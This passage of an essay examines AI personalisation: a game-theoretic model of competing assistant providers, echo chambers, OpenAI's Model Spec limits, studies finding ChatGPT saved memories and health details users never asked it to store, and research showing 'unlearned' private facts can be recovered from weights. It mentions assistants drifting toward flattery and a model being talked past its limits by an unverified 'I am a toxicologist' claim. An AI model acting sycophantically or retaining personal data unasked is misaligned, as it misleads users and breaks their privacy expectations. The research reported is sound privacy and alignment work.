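Gârbacea assumes that companies want to serve their users well. *Personalization Aids Pluralistic Alignment Under Competition* (Collina, Goel and colleagues, 2026) examines what happens when they don't, as when a drug manufacturer sponsors an assistant for doctors and wants it to recommend the manufacturer's own products. The paper studies a game in which each provider commits to a way of conversing, then each user picks the provider that serves them best and makes a decision. Providers can converse differently with each user in the personalised version of the game, but must commit to one public way of conversing with everybody in the anonymous version.

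An adapted version of their main example shows the difference. Two rival bakeries ask which of ten new flavours will sell, and both providers know the answer. A bakery gets 0.9 for launching the right flavour, 0.1 for launching nothing and 0 for launching a wrong one. A random guess is worth 0.09 on average, so a bakery that learns nothing launches nothing. The first provider gets 1/3 if the first bakery succeeds and 2/3 if the second launches nothing. The second provider has the opposite interests.

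If the providers have to be anonymous, telling one bakery the flavour means telling both. A provider that stays silent gets 2/3 and one that reveals the flavour gets 1/3, so the market can settle with both providers silent and each bakery getting 0.1. If the providers can personalise, the first can tell only the first bakery and gain 1/3 without losing anything, and the second can do the same with the second bakery. Competition therefore forces both providers to help, which raises each bakery to 0.9 but leaves each provider with 1/3, less than if both had stayed silent.

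The general result needs a condition that Collina and colleagues call Weak Market Alignment. Let $F_{j,i}$ be how much provider $j$ likes what user $i$ does. Each provider's total payoff has to be roughly a sum of separate terms, one per user, with weights $\lambda_{j,i} \ge 0$. Each user's own payoff also has to be roughly a combination of the providers' interests in that user:

$$u_i \approx \sum_j w_{j,i}\,F_{j,i} + c_i, \qquad w_{j,i} \ge 0,$$

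where $c_i$ is a constant. No single provider has to share the user's goals, but between them their interests have to add up to the user's. In every equilibrium of the personalised game, user $i$ then gets at least

$$u_i^* - 2\varepsilon_U - 2\varepsilon_P \sum_{j} \frac{w_{j,i}}{\lambda_{j,i}}.$$

Here $u_i^*$ is the most the user could get from a perfectly aligned provider that knew only what all the relevant providers know, $\varepsilon_U$ and $\varepsilon_P$ are the errors in the two approximations, and the sum covers providers with $w_{j,i}$ above zero. The bound holds because, if a user were doing worse, any of these providers could win the user over by offering the ideal conversation, without changing anything for anyone else. At least one would gain by doing so, so the situation would not be an equilibrium.

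The last term matters for fairness because it grows as providers care less about a user, so people whom no company much wants as customers would get the least protection. Suppose one provider is relevant, $w_{j,i}$ is 1 and $\varepsilon_P$ is 0.01. If $\lambda_{j,i}$ is 0.5, the user loses at most 0.04 through this term. If $\lambda_{j,i}$ is 0.01, the limit is 2, and since payoffs run only from 0 to 1, the theorem guarantees that user nothing.

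When someone with quite different interests joins, existing users keep their guarantee in the personalised game but can lose it in the anonymous one. Collina and colleagues construct a case in which a provider tells its only user the truth, which gives her a utility of 1. A second user then arrives whom the provider would rather keep inactive, so it stops telling either user anything, and the first user's utility falls to 2/3.

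The other assumptions are hard to meet. Users have to know which provider is best for them and be free to choose it, which is harder if another provider holds years of their history. Each provider's interest in one user also has to be independent of its interest in the others. A company that wants as many votes as possible for a candidate meets this condition, but one that cares only whether the candidate wins does not, because the value of each vote then depends on how other people vote.

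Collina and colleagues tested whether Weak Market Alignment is realistic using OpinionQA, a collection of American survey questions. They treated demographic groups as users and language models as providers, and measured an answer's value to a group by the share of the group that had chosen it. The condition held fairly well and the fit improved as they added models, although some groups were harder to fit than others. A stricter condition, which can also protect users in the anonymous game, had errors about 40% larger.

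This is useful evidence about the shape of people's preferences. But the models were not competing, and the test gave every group equal weight and included no error in the providers' payoffs, so it did not cover the case where the guarantee does not protect neglected users. An answer's popularity within a group is also a poor measure of its value for health questions.

The result supports personalisation but not weights in particular, because a provider could converse differently with each user through either weights or context. One of the theorems is close to the argument for context. Under the stricter condition, an anonymous provider can use the first turn to ask users which type they are, then give each type its own best conversation. The users have no reason to lie. Asking uses up one turn, which is a small loss if the conversation is long.

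### Echo chambers and personalisation within bounds

In the model, competition gives users what they want, which is also what is good for them. In practice, people may choose the assistant that agrees with them, which would make sycophancy a selling point. Gârbacea worries about filter bubbles, in which a system keeps supplying views a person already holds. An assistant could create a stronger bubble than a news feed does, because it also summarises and interprets what people read. If everyone's assistant did this, citizens might lose the common facts they need to argue productively. A person might also stop reconsidering their values because nothing challenged them.

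In Jain and colleagues' study of students, a model that correctly inferred a student's politics shifted its explanations towards those views, which gives the worry some support. The study does not show that people's opinions then drifted apart, which would take months or years to observe.

Giving everyone the same model carries the opposite risk. Gârbacea cites a 2026 study in which extensive use of language models increased the number of essays that stayed neutral on a contested question by nearly 70%. If the same model makes everyone's drafts more neutral, disagreement may disappear from public writing even though people still disagree.

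Gârbacea proposes personalising within limits, an idea that Hannah Rose Kirk and colleagues developed in 2023 as "personalisation within bounds". In their three-tier proposal, national or international law sets restrictions that nobody can switch off, the model's provider adds its own requirements, and users can adapt whatever is left. This answers the complaint that a billion personalised assistants would have no common standards to audit, because auditors could check the upper two tiers across all users and leave the lowest to the people it affects. The difficult part is deciding which behaviour belongs in which tier.

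### Which rules should be the same for everyone

Gârbacea sorts behaviour by whom it affects. Style, tone and level of detail mainly affect the user, so they can vary freely. Factual accuracy, safety-critical information and content that harms other people should not vary, whatever the user prefers. Value-laden and sensitive subjects fall in between, and there personalisation needs safeguards such as transparency and user control. Applied to six examples, this gives roughly the following:

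| Example | What can vary | What should stay the same |
|---|---|---|
| Tone | Warm or blunt, formal or casual | Whether the model mentions a serious problem |
| Language | The language, dialect and reading level | The facts and warnings in the answer |
| Religious observance | Food, dates and customs, if the user has stated them | Health risks, and not guessing a faith from a name |
| Political framing | A one-sided case, if the user asks for one | The facts, and a balanced treatment by default |
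| Medical facts | The explanation, and advice that depends on the patient | The evidence and the rules for applying it |
| Help with harming others | How the model words its refusal | The refusal |

The same rule often gives different people different answers. A safe dose of a medicine depends on weight, age and other prescriptions, so two people who differ in these should be told different doses. The same rule sets the dose for both, and preferring a larger dose does not change the rule.

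Considering whom the behaviour affects does not settle every case. Someone with diabetes who wants to fast for Ramadan mainly risks their own health, so by that test the assistant could do as they wish. But a warning about low blood sugar is safety-critical information, which Gârbacea rightly wants everyone to get. An assistant can respect the wish to fast, help the person plan for it with a doctor, and still describe the danger as plainly as it would to anyone else. It should not leave out the warning because the user is devout, or lecture them about religion.

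Personalising tone can also do harm, because it can change which facts a user receives. For example, a model using a gentle tone might omit that a business plan will lose money.

### Firm boundaries in OpenAI's Model Spec

The Model Spec is OpenAI's public description of how it wants its models to behave. The October 2026 version combines firm boundaries with service to what each user values. *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, OpenAI's announcement of that version, explains that models need to understand people's intentions and values so that they can use good judgement when instructions don't cover a situation. OpenAI organises the Spec around five values: faithfulness to human intent, harm minimisation, honesty and transparency, human agency, and care.

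According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), OpenAI writes the Model Spec and sets the boundaries, developers direct their applications within them, and users direct the model's work within both. This arrangement closely resembles the lower two tiers of Kirk and colleagues' scheme. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI rewrites its AI rulebook around five core values*, reports that most of the rules are defaults that developers and users can change, with firm limits only where people need protection. OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) included the principle that nobody should ever use its models to facilitate severe harms such as acts of violence. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, finds these "red lines" unchanged in the new edition.

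The company removed most of its detailed style guidance so that style can follow people's preferences. Its default for politics is stricter, to counter echo chambers. A user can ask for a particular perspective, but the model should not adopt one just because it thinks the user would like to hear it, Newsroom America reports. Anna could ask for the best case for a wealth tax, but her assistant should not start making that case just because her emails suggest she would agree.

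KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026) describes a new section of OpenAI's Model Spec on memories and other context. Under its rules, the model should separate what a user said from what it inferred, and should not turn a single request into a lasting preference. An inferred preference can never override an explicit instruction from the same or a higher level. For example, if a hospital's app requires full dosage instructions, the model cannot shorten them because a user's past chats suggest impatience.

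OpenAI also wants users never to have to wonder whether they would have got a better answer without personalisation. This applies the "nobody worse off" standard to each person, which is stricter than applying it to groups. By that standard, personalisation would have failed the native speakers who got the wrong level of explanation. A service could test for such failures by answering a sample of requests with and without personalisation and having users compare the answers.

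The Spec describes OpenAI's aims, and the company admits that its models do not yet fully follow it. Mowshowitz also complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers, and so teach the model little about hard cases. In one fairly easy example, a user has told the assistant that she is pregnant, and it should not reveal this in a message it drafts to her colleagues. A harder case would be a user who wants encouragement to stop taking a medicine she finds unpleasant, where respect for her choices and care for her health conflict.

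According to the passages that Mowshowitz quotes, the model in such cases can mention consequences that a person may have overlooked and help them reflect, but it should not treat its prediction of what they would eventually decide as a decision they have made. This limits personalisation, because the model should not choose for someone however much information it has about them.

### Who sets the boundaries, and why they must hold

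In *Inside our approach to the Model Spec* (2026), OpenAI says it wants AI that more people can understand and "help shape", without control concentrated in a few hands. It publishes the Spec and has asked the public where they disagree with it. But OpenAI still decides what to change, and the Spec is the only source of its models' highest-level instructions.

OpenAI decides both what counts as style and what users may override, and two of the changes that Mowshowitz criticises show how much this power covers. OpenAI removed sections on loving humanity and being curious, which it described as style guidance but Mowshowitz thinks were values. It also moved the rule about controlling an action's side effects from the highest level to one that users can override.

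Letting people set the values of their own models, as advocates of decentralised alignment propose, is reasonable for tone and religious observance. It works badly for harm to others, because the victim does not choose the model. Competition does not help the victim either, since it rewards companies for pleasing their customers. Legislatures and courts are therefore the strongest candidates for setting limits on personalisation, because they also answer to the people who might be harmed. Laws are slow and differ between countries, so companies will have to fill gaps. Gârbacea proposes that they do so through open deliberation, with a way for people to contest the result.

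A boundary, whatever its source, has to hold even when the context contains a request for an exception, because the model usually cannot check what it reads. The text may come from a stranger, an old note or a user who is lying. Suppose the sentence "I am a toxicologist" were enough to unlock instructions for making a poison. If 1,000 real toxicologists each gained one unit of benefit and one murderer used the same sentence, the exception would do more harm than good whenever a murder did more than 1,000 units of harm. The sentence would also spread, and more murderers could learn it while the number of toxicologists stayed the same. A service that wants to help toxicologists can verify their credentials outside the conversation and give their accounts different permissions.

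The same reasoning applies even more strongly to inferred preferences. Years of chats about hunting may be good evidence that Ben would like venison recipes, but they don't justify helping him threaten a neighbour.

A limit that is the same for everyone can still be unfair if the model applies it unevenly. Suppose a filter blocks dangerous requests equally well in every language, but wrongly blocks 1% of harmless requests in English and 4% in Yoruba. Someone who makes 25 harmless requests a month would be wrongly refused about once every four months in English and once a month in Yoruba. A service should therefore measure both wrongful refusals and harmful answers for each group.

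## Inspecting, correcting, deleting and moving personal information

A user who keeps getting unsuitable answers may want to see what the service holds about her and change it. Suppose Anna learns from her doctor that her nut allergy was a misdiagnosis and asks the service to delete its record of the allergy. How much work this takes depends on whether the service stores that information in a text memory, in an adapter trained for her, or in a shared model trained on many people's chats, including hers.

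| What Anna wants | Text memory | Personal adapter | Shared model trained on her chats |
|---|---|---|---|
| To see the record | Read the notes | Read the training examples, if the service kept them | Question the model, which may prove little |
| To correct it | Edit a line | Retrain the adapter | Wait for a new model, or override the old one with a note |
| To delete it | Delete the note and every copy | Discard the adapter, or retrain it without the allergy | Retrain the model, or use an approximate method |
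| To take it elsewhere | Copy the text | Possible only if the new provider runs the same base model | Not possible |

### Deleting a note and its copies

Anna can delete the line "Allergic to nuts" in a second, and her next request will reach the model without it. But the service may hold the same fact elsewhere. *Eternal Sunshine of the Spotless Chat*, a lawyers' guide to AI memory (Loomba and Leong, 2026), lists user profiles, conversation summaries, and embeddings, which are lists of numbers that let software search text by meaning. The chat in which Anna mentioned the allergy may also remain, along with backups and logs of the text sent to the model for earlier requests. If the assistant compiles notes from old chats in the background, as ChatGPT does, it could recreate the deleted note. The model could also infer the allergy from a related note, such as "asks for nut-free bakeries".

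To delete the fact completely, the service has to find all these copies, which is much easier if every note records where it came from. Anna could instead replace the note with "Not allergic to nuts; the earlier diagnosis was wrong". This would help stop the old fact from coming back, but would leave health information on file.

Logs that a service keeps for good reasons can also retain information a person has deleted. The access log in Stanford HAI's proposed store of notes also records every change, and software cannot remove entries from it. If the log copied the text of each note, it would preserve the note about Anna's allergy after she had deleted it, so it should record only that an entry changed. Gwern's unalterable log of a person's life has the same problem, but it can't leave out the text because its purpose is to keep it.

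### How transparent text memory is

Supporters of context often point out that users can read it, but users seem to choose very little of what goes into it. Werdmuller's *ChatGPT knows everything about its users* (2026) quotes an October 2026 Futurism report that ChatGPT had created 96% of the memories in a study without users asking it to, and that 28% contained personal data as defined by EU law.

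The figures come from *The Algorithmic Self-Portrait*, by Dash, Wu and colleagues (2026). They studied 80 ChatGPT users, nearly all from Europe and the United States, who had requested their data under EU law and then donated it. The 80 came from a group of 300 described in *Bowling with ChatGPT* (2026), who were recruited through a crowdsourcing site and each had at least 100 conversations. Sixty-five of the 80 had saved memories, 2,050 in total.

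To work out who had started each memory, Dash and colleagues searched the user's preceding message for terms such as "remember", "save" and "forget". They found a request in 84 cases, or 4%. The 96% are the cases where this keyword search found no request. It could have missed some, such as "from now on, use grams", but probably not enough to change the overall finding.

The 28% figure is less reliable, because GPT-4o labelled the memories using the legal definitions, and its labels matched those of human annotators only 74% of the time on average in a sample of 100. The share of memories that count as personal data under EU law is probably higher, since the law covers any information that relates to an identifiable person and ChatGPT links every memory to an account. The findings on sensitive data are more worrying. ChatGPT had stored health information about 35% of the participants, although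 OpenAI's policy was not to save such details unless the user asked.

GPT-4o classified 77% of the memories as stating or paraphrasing the user's words and 14% as logical inferences. The other 9% had weak support or none. One user asked for bands like Nirvana, and ChatGPT recorded that the user liked Nirvana.

Zaman and Hoque (2026), in *Vulnerabilities in Personalization*, found much the same in 7,051 memories from 766 users in India, Brazil, Nigeria and Pakistan. Their keyword search, which allowed for misspellings, found no user request to save 95% of the memories. A language model flagged 41% as containing health disclosures, but most of these were details such as age or occupation, and the same model rated 82% of all the memories as posing no privacy risk. Some entries recorded a passing symptom as a lasting trait, such as a "persistent dry cough". When Zaman and Hoque tried the feature,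 ChatGPT did not always show a notice that it had updated its memory.

Both studies cover ChatGPT's older list of saved memories. The system that replaced it in June 2026 also draws on past chats, so a user who reads only her saved notes may miss much of what affects an answer. Because context is text, the service could show Anna everything the model read for a particular answer, and it would have to do so for the context to be transparent.

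### Removing one fact from an adapter

An adapter is easy to discard. The service deletes the file, its backups and the training examples, and Anna goes back to the shared model. But she also loses the preferences for short answers and metric units that the adapter had learned.

To remove only the allergy, the service can train a new adapter on her other examples. Salemi and Zamani report 16 minutes per adapter, which is practical for an occasional request. But the service must have kept the examples and must find every one that mentions the allergy. If the adapter is generated from a text profile, the service only has to edit the profile.

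The new adapter may still avoid nuts. If Anna's history contains 40 recipes and none has nuts, training could teach the model to leave nuts out even though no example mentions an allergy. *We Should Distinguish Unlearning From Untraining* (Triantafillou, Humayun and colleagues, 2026) separates two goals that people often confuse. Untraining removes the effect of particular examples, and unlearning removes the whole pattern that the examples illustrate. The paper classes a request to delete someone's data as untraining, and notes that a model may still get a deleted example right by generalising from others. Anna wants to eat walnuts again, so the service would also have to remove the pattern, by dropping the nut-free recipes or adding some with nuts.

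### Retraining and approximate unlearning

If the company has trained a shared model on Anna's chats, the sure way to remove their influence is to retrain the model from scratch without them. For a leading model, this is far too expensive to do for each request. The company can leave her chats out of its next model, but the old one stays in use until then. If the company has released the old model's weights, it cannot recall them.

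Approximate unlearning alters the existing model so that it resembles the one that retraining would have produced. Let $D$ be the training data, $F$ the part to forget, $A(D \setminus F)$ a model trained without that part, and $U$ the altered model. Training involves chance, so running it twice gives slightly different weights, and the definition compares probabilities. For every set $R$ of possible models,

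$$\Pr[U \in R] \le e^{\varepsilon}\Pr[A(D \setminus F) \in R] + \delta,$$

and the same has to hold with $U$ and $A(D \setminus F)$ exchanged. With $\varepsilon = 0.1$ and $\delta = 0$, no outcome is more than about 10.5% likelier under one procedure than under the other. If both are zero, the two procedures are indistinguishable and the unlearning is exact.

Checking directly whether an altered large model matches one retrained without the deleted material would mean retraining the model many times, which altering it is supposed to avoid. Researchers therefore often ask the altered model about the deleted material and count a failure to answer as success. Yoon, Jun and No (2026), in *Position*, object that a model can pass this test by refusing to answer, even though its weights still hold the information. They want researchers to reserve the term "machine unlearning" for methods that aim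 to match a retrained model.

Suppression can still be useful. According to OpenAI's *Training data summary pursuant to California Civil Code Section 3111*, people can ask the company to remove certain personal information from ChatGPT's responses. If Anna worries that a stranger might ask ChatGPT about her, removal from responses could be enough, though it gives her less protection against someone who obtains the weights.

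### How well unlearning works

Hu, Tian and colleagues (2026), in *On the Recoverability of Private Information Unlearning in Large Language Models*, tested this with 400 invented people, each with a year of birth, blood type, postcode and social insurance number. They used LoRA to train two models, with 7 and 8 billion parameters, until the models could recite every fact, then applied five unlearning methods to a few of the facts. The experiment is therefore fairly similar to removing one fact from an adapter.

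Three of the methods train the model to give the correct answer a lower probability. A model trained with one of them produced nonsense when the researchers asked for a deleted postcode. But the training had pushed the correct characters to the bottom of the model's ranking, so the researchers recovered about 97% of the postcodes' characters by choosing the least likely letter or digit at each step.

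Another method trains the model to say that it does not know. Here the researchers allowed only characters that could form a valid answer and chose the likeliest. The table gives the average error for the 7-billion-parameter model, where 0% means that every answer was exactly right:

| Deleted fact | Error when asked normally | Error when restricted to valid answers |
|---|---|---|
| Blood type | 85% | 10% |
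| Year of birth | 82% | 3% |
| Postcode | 47% | 13% |
| Social insurance number | 53% | 33% |

The fifth method resisted these attacks much better, although a wider search still came closer to the deleted postcodes than random guessing did. In a model trained without the deleted facts, choosing the least likely characters did only about as well as random guessing.

The postcode test covered only five people, and the attack needs the model's internal probabilities. An ordinary chatbot user could not easily carry it out, but a company that bought the weights could. The models had also memorised each fact from four differently worded questions. A shared model whose training data mentioned Anna's allergy only once, among trillions of tokens, may never have memorised it.

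Deleted material can also return by accident. In *Unlearning Isn't Deletion*, Xu, Yue and colleagues (2025) used a method that, at its gentlest setting, lowered one model's accuracy on the material from 78.9% to about 71%. Training the model once more on the same material brought accuracy back to about 77%. This is a harsh test, since anyone who has the deleted text has little need to recover it from the model. But training on unrelated text also revived some of the lost knowledge, though more slowly. The researchers found one case in which removal seemed lasting and limited to its target, so this kind of deletion may be achievable.

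Companies often compress a model's weights to make it cheaper to run. Khan (2026), in *DurableUn*, tested seven unlearning methods and found that compressing the weights to 4 bits each could restore content that the model seemed to have forgotten, while compressing them to 8 bits did not. Hu and colleagues found that compression alone recovered little of the private data in their tests, so the risk probably varies with the method and the material.

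Unlearning also usually requires the data that the model is supposed to forget. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) points out that a company then has to keep the data until the unlearning is finished, and proposes saving less revealing information during training and using that instead. With an ordinary method, the service would have to keep Anna's chat about her allergy to remove its influence.

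It is much easier to keep a chat out of training in the first place. But the chatbot developers examined in *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (2025) all trained on users' chats by default, and some offered no way to opt out. Stanford HAI's *Be Careful What You Tell Your AI Chatbot* reports that there were six developers and that some keep the data indefinitely. Anthropic's *How do you use personal data in model training* says the company separates chats from the user's ID before training on them. That makes it harder to connect the chats with Anna, but it may also make them harder to find if she later asks the company to remove them.

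### Stored records and trained models under European law

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) defines personal data as any information relating to an identified or identifiable person, so it covers Anna's note. Article 15 entitles her to a copy and Article 16 to the correction of errors. Article 17 lets her have data erased in certain circumstances, such as when she withdraws the consent the service relied on, but a company can keep what it needs for legal claims. Article 9 gives health data extra protection. Loomba and Leong add that California's privacy law treats the inferences in a consumer's profile as personal information, so a company can have the same duties for its guesses about a user as for her own statements.

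The GDPR does not mention model weights, but the European Data Protection Board, which brings together the EU's national regulators, issued an opinion on them in December 2024. Under that opinion, a model trained on personal data counts as anonymous only if the chance of anyone extracting the data from it, or obtaining them by asking it questions, is insignificant. Regulators have to judge this case by case, considering all the means that someone is reasonably likely to use. If a company has trained a model unlawfully, regulators can go as far as ordering its deletion. Jones (2026) also notes this remedy in *Character.AI’s December Bankruptcy Sale is Too Soon to Protect Kids’ Data*.

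Anna's adapter would be hard to call anonymous, because the service trained it on her data and keeps it under her account. A shared model might count as anonymous if nobody can get her data out of it. Hu and colleagues' attack suggests that teaching the model to say "I don't know" may not prevent this, at least where others can obtain the weights.

### Moving to another provider

Article 20 of the GDPR lets people obtain the data they have provided to a company in a machine-readable format and pass it to another company. This would cover Anna's statement that she was allergic to nuts. It may not cover a habit that the software inferred, and it probably does not cover an adapter.

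Personal information stored as text is easy to move, even between competing assistants. *A Durable Synthesis of You* (Gaertner, 2026) describes an import tool that Google launched in March 2026. Gemini supplies a prompt, which the user pastes into her old assistant. The old assistant replies with a summary of what it has stored about her, and she pastes that into Gemini. The two companies do not need to cooperate or agree on a format.

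But Anna moves the old assistant's description of her records, not the records themselves. The summary may leave things out. It may also fail to distinguish what she said from what the software guessed, so that a guess reaches Gemini presented as something she said. She can at least read and edit the text before adding it. The old provider still has its own copy until she deletes it separately.

Stanford HAI's proposal for portable personal memory addresses some of these weaknesses. Each entry would carry its source, date and level of confidence, and the system would keep a person's own statements strictly separate from inferences. In one example, a girl named Alice switches maths apps and gives the new one access only to her maths results and learning preferences. The new app adjusts its lessons on the first day and adds her progress to the same profile.

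She could withdraw the new app's access at any time. This would stop the app from reading her profile again, but it would not remove what the app had already copied or trained on. The workshop did not settle how a withdrawal should spread through connected services. The proposal also needs standards that do not yet exist, including a shared format for preferences and facts and a common way to grant permission. Earlier attempts to give people their own data stores struggled partly because users had to run the storage themselves.

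### The sale of Character.AI

Character.AI, a service for chatting with fictional characters, filed for bankruptcy in October 2026 and put its assets up for sale. State attorneys general said these included the chat histories of more than 21 million American accounts, 2.1 million of them belonging to minors (Harrison Dupré, 2026, *Bankrupt Chatbot Startup Looking to Sell Troves of Child Data*). Forty-two attorneys general opposed the sale. On November 30, the minors' chats were still due to be auctioned the next day (Hong, 2026, *Character.AI will auction chats from 2.1 million minors' accounts Tuesday*).

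On December 2, the company announced that the buyer would not receive any under-18s' accounts or associated data. The announcement, *Character.ai Announces Successful Completion of Section 363 Sales Auction* (2026), puts the winning bid for the platform at over $32 million. The sale still needs court approval, with hearings scheduled for December 7 and 8.

The company can exclude these records because each chat belongs to an account. The exclusion relies on the ages the company has on file, so the sale may still include chats from a 15-year-old who signed up as an adult. Excluding records from the sale does not delete them, and the announcement does not mention deletion.

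The sale does include the company's AI models. According to Jones, Character.AI's documentation says that it trains models on users' interactions, so the buyer may get models that learned partly from chats it is not allowed to have. The company excluded minors' accounts from the sale, but nobody can remove any influence their chats had on the model weights in the same way. The attorneys general had asked the court to exclude models trained on sensitive data as well. They cited earlier cases in which the US Federal Trade Commission required the weight-loss company WW International and the photo app Everalbum to destroy models built with data they should not have used.

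Character.AI told its proposed buyer that it had kept records of where each model's training data came from and which consents applied. If the records are accurate, a court could identify the affected models and order the company to withhold or retrain only those.

Separate records also make personal information easier to sell. Adults' chat histories will pass to the buyer with their accounts, so that they can keep using the service. The buyer will be able to read those conversations directly, whereas extracting them from a model's weights would be slow and unreliable.
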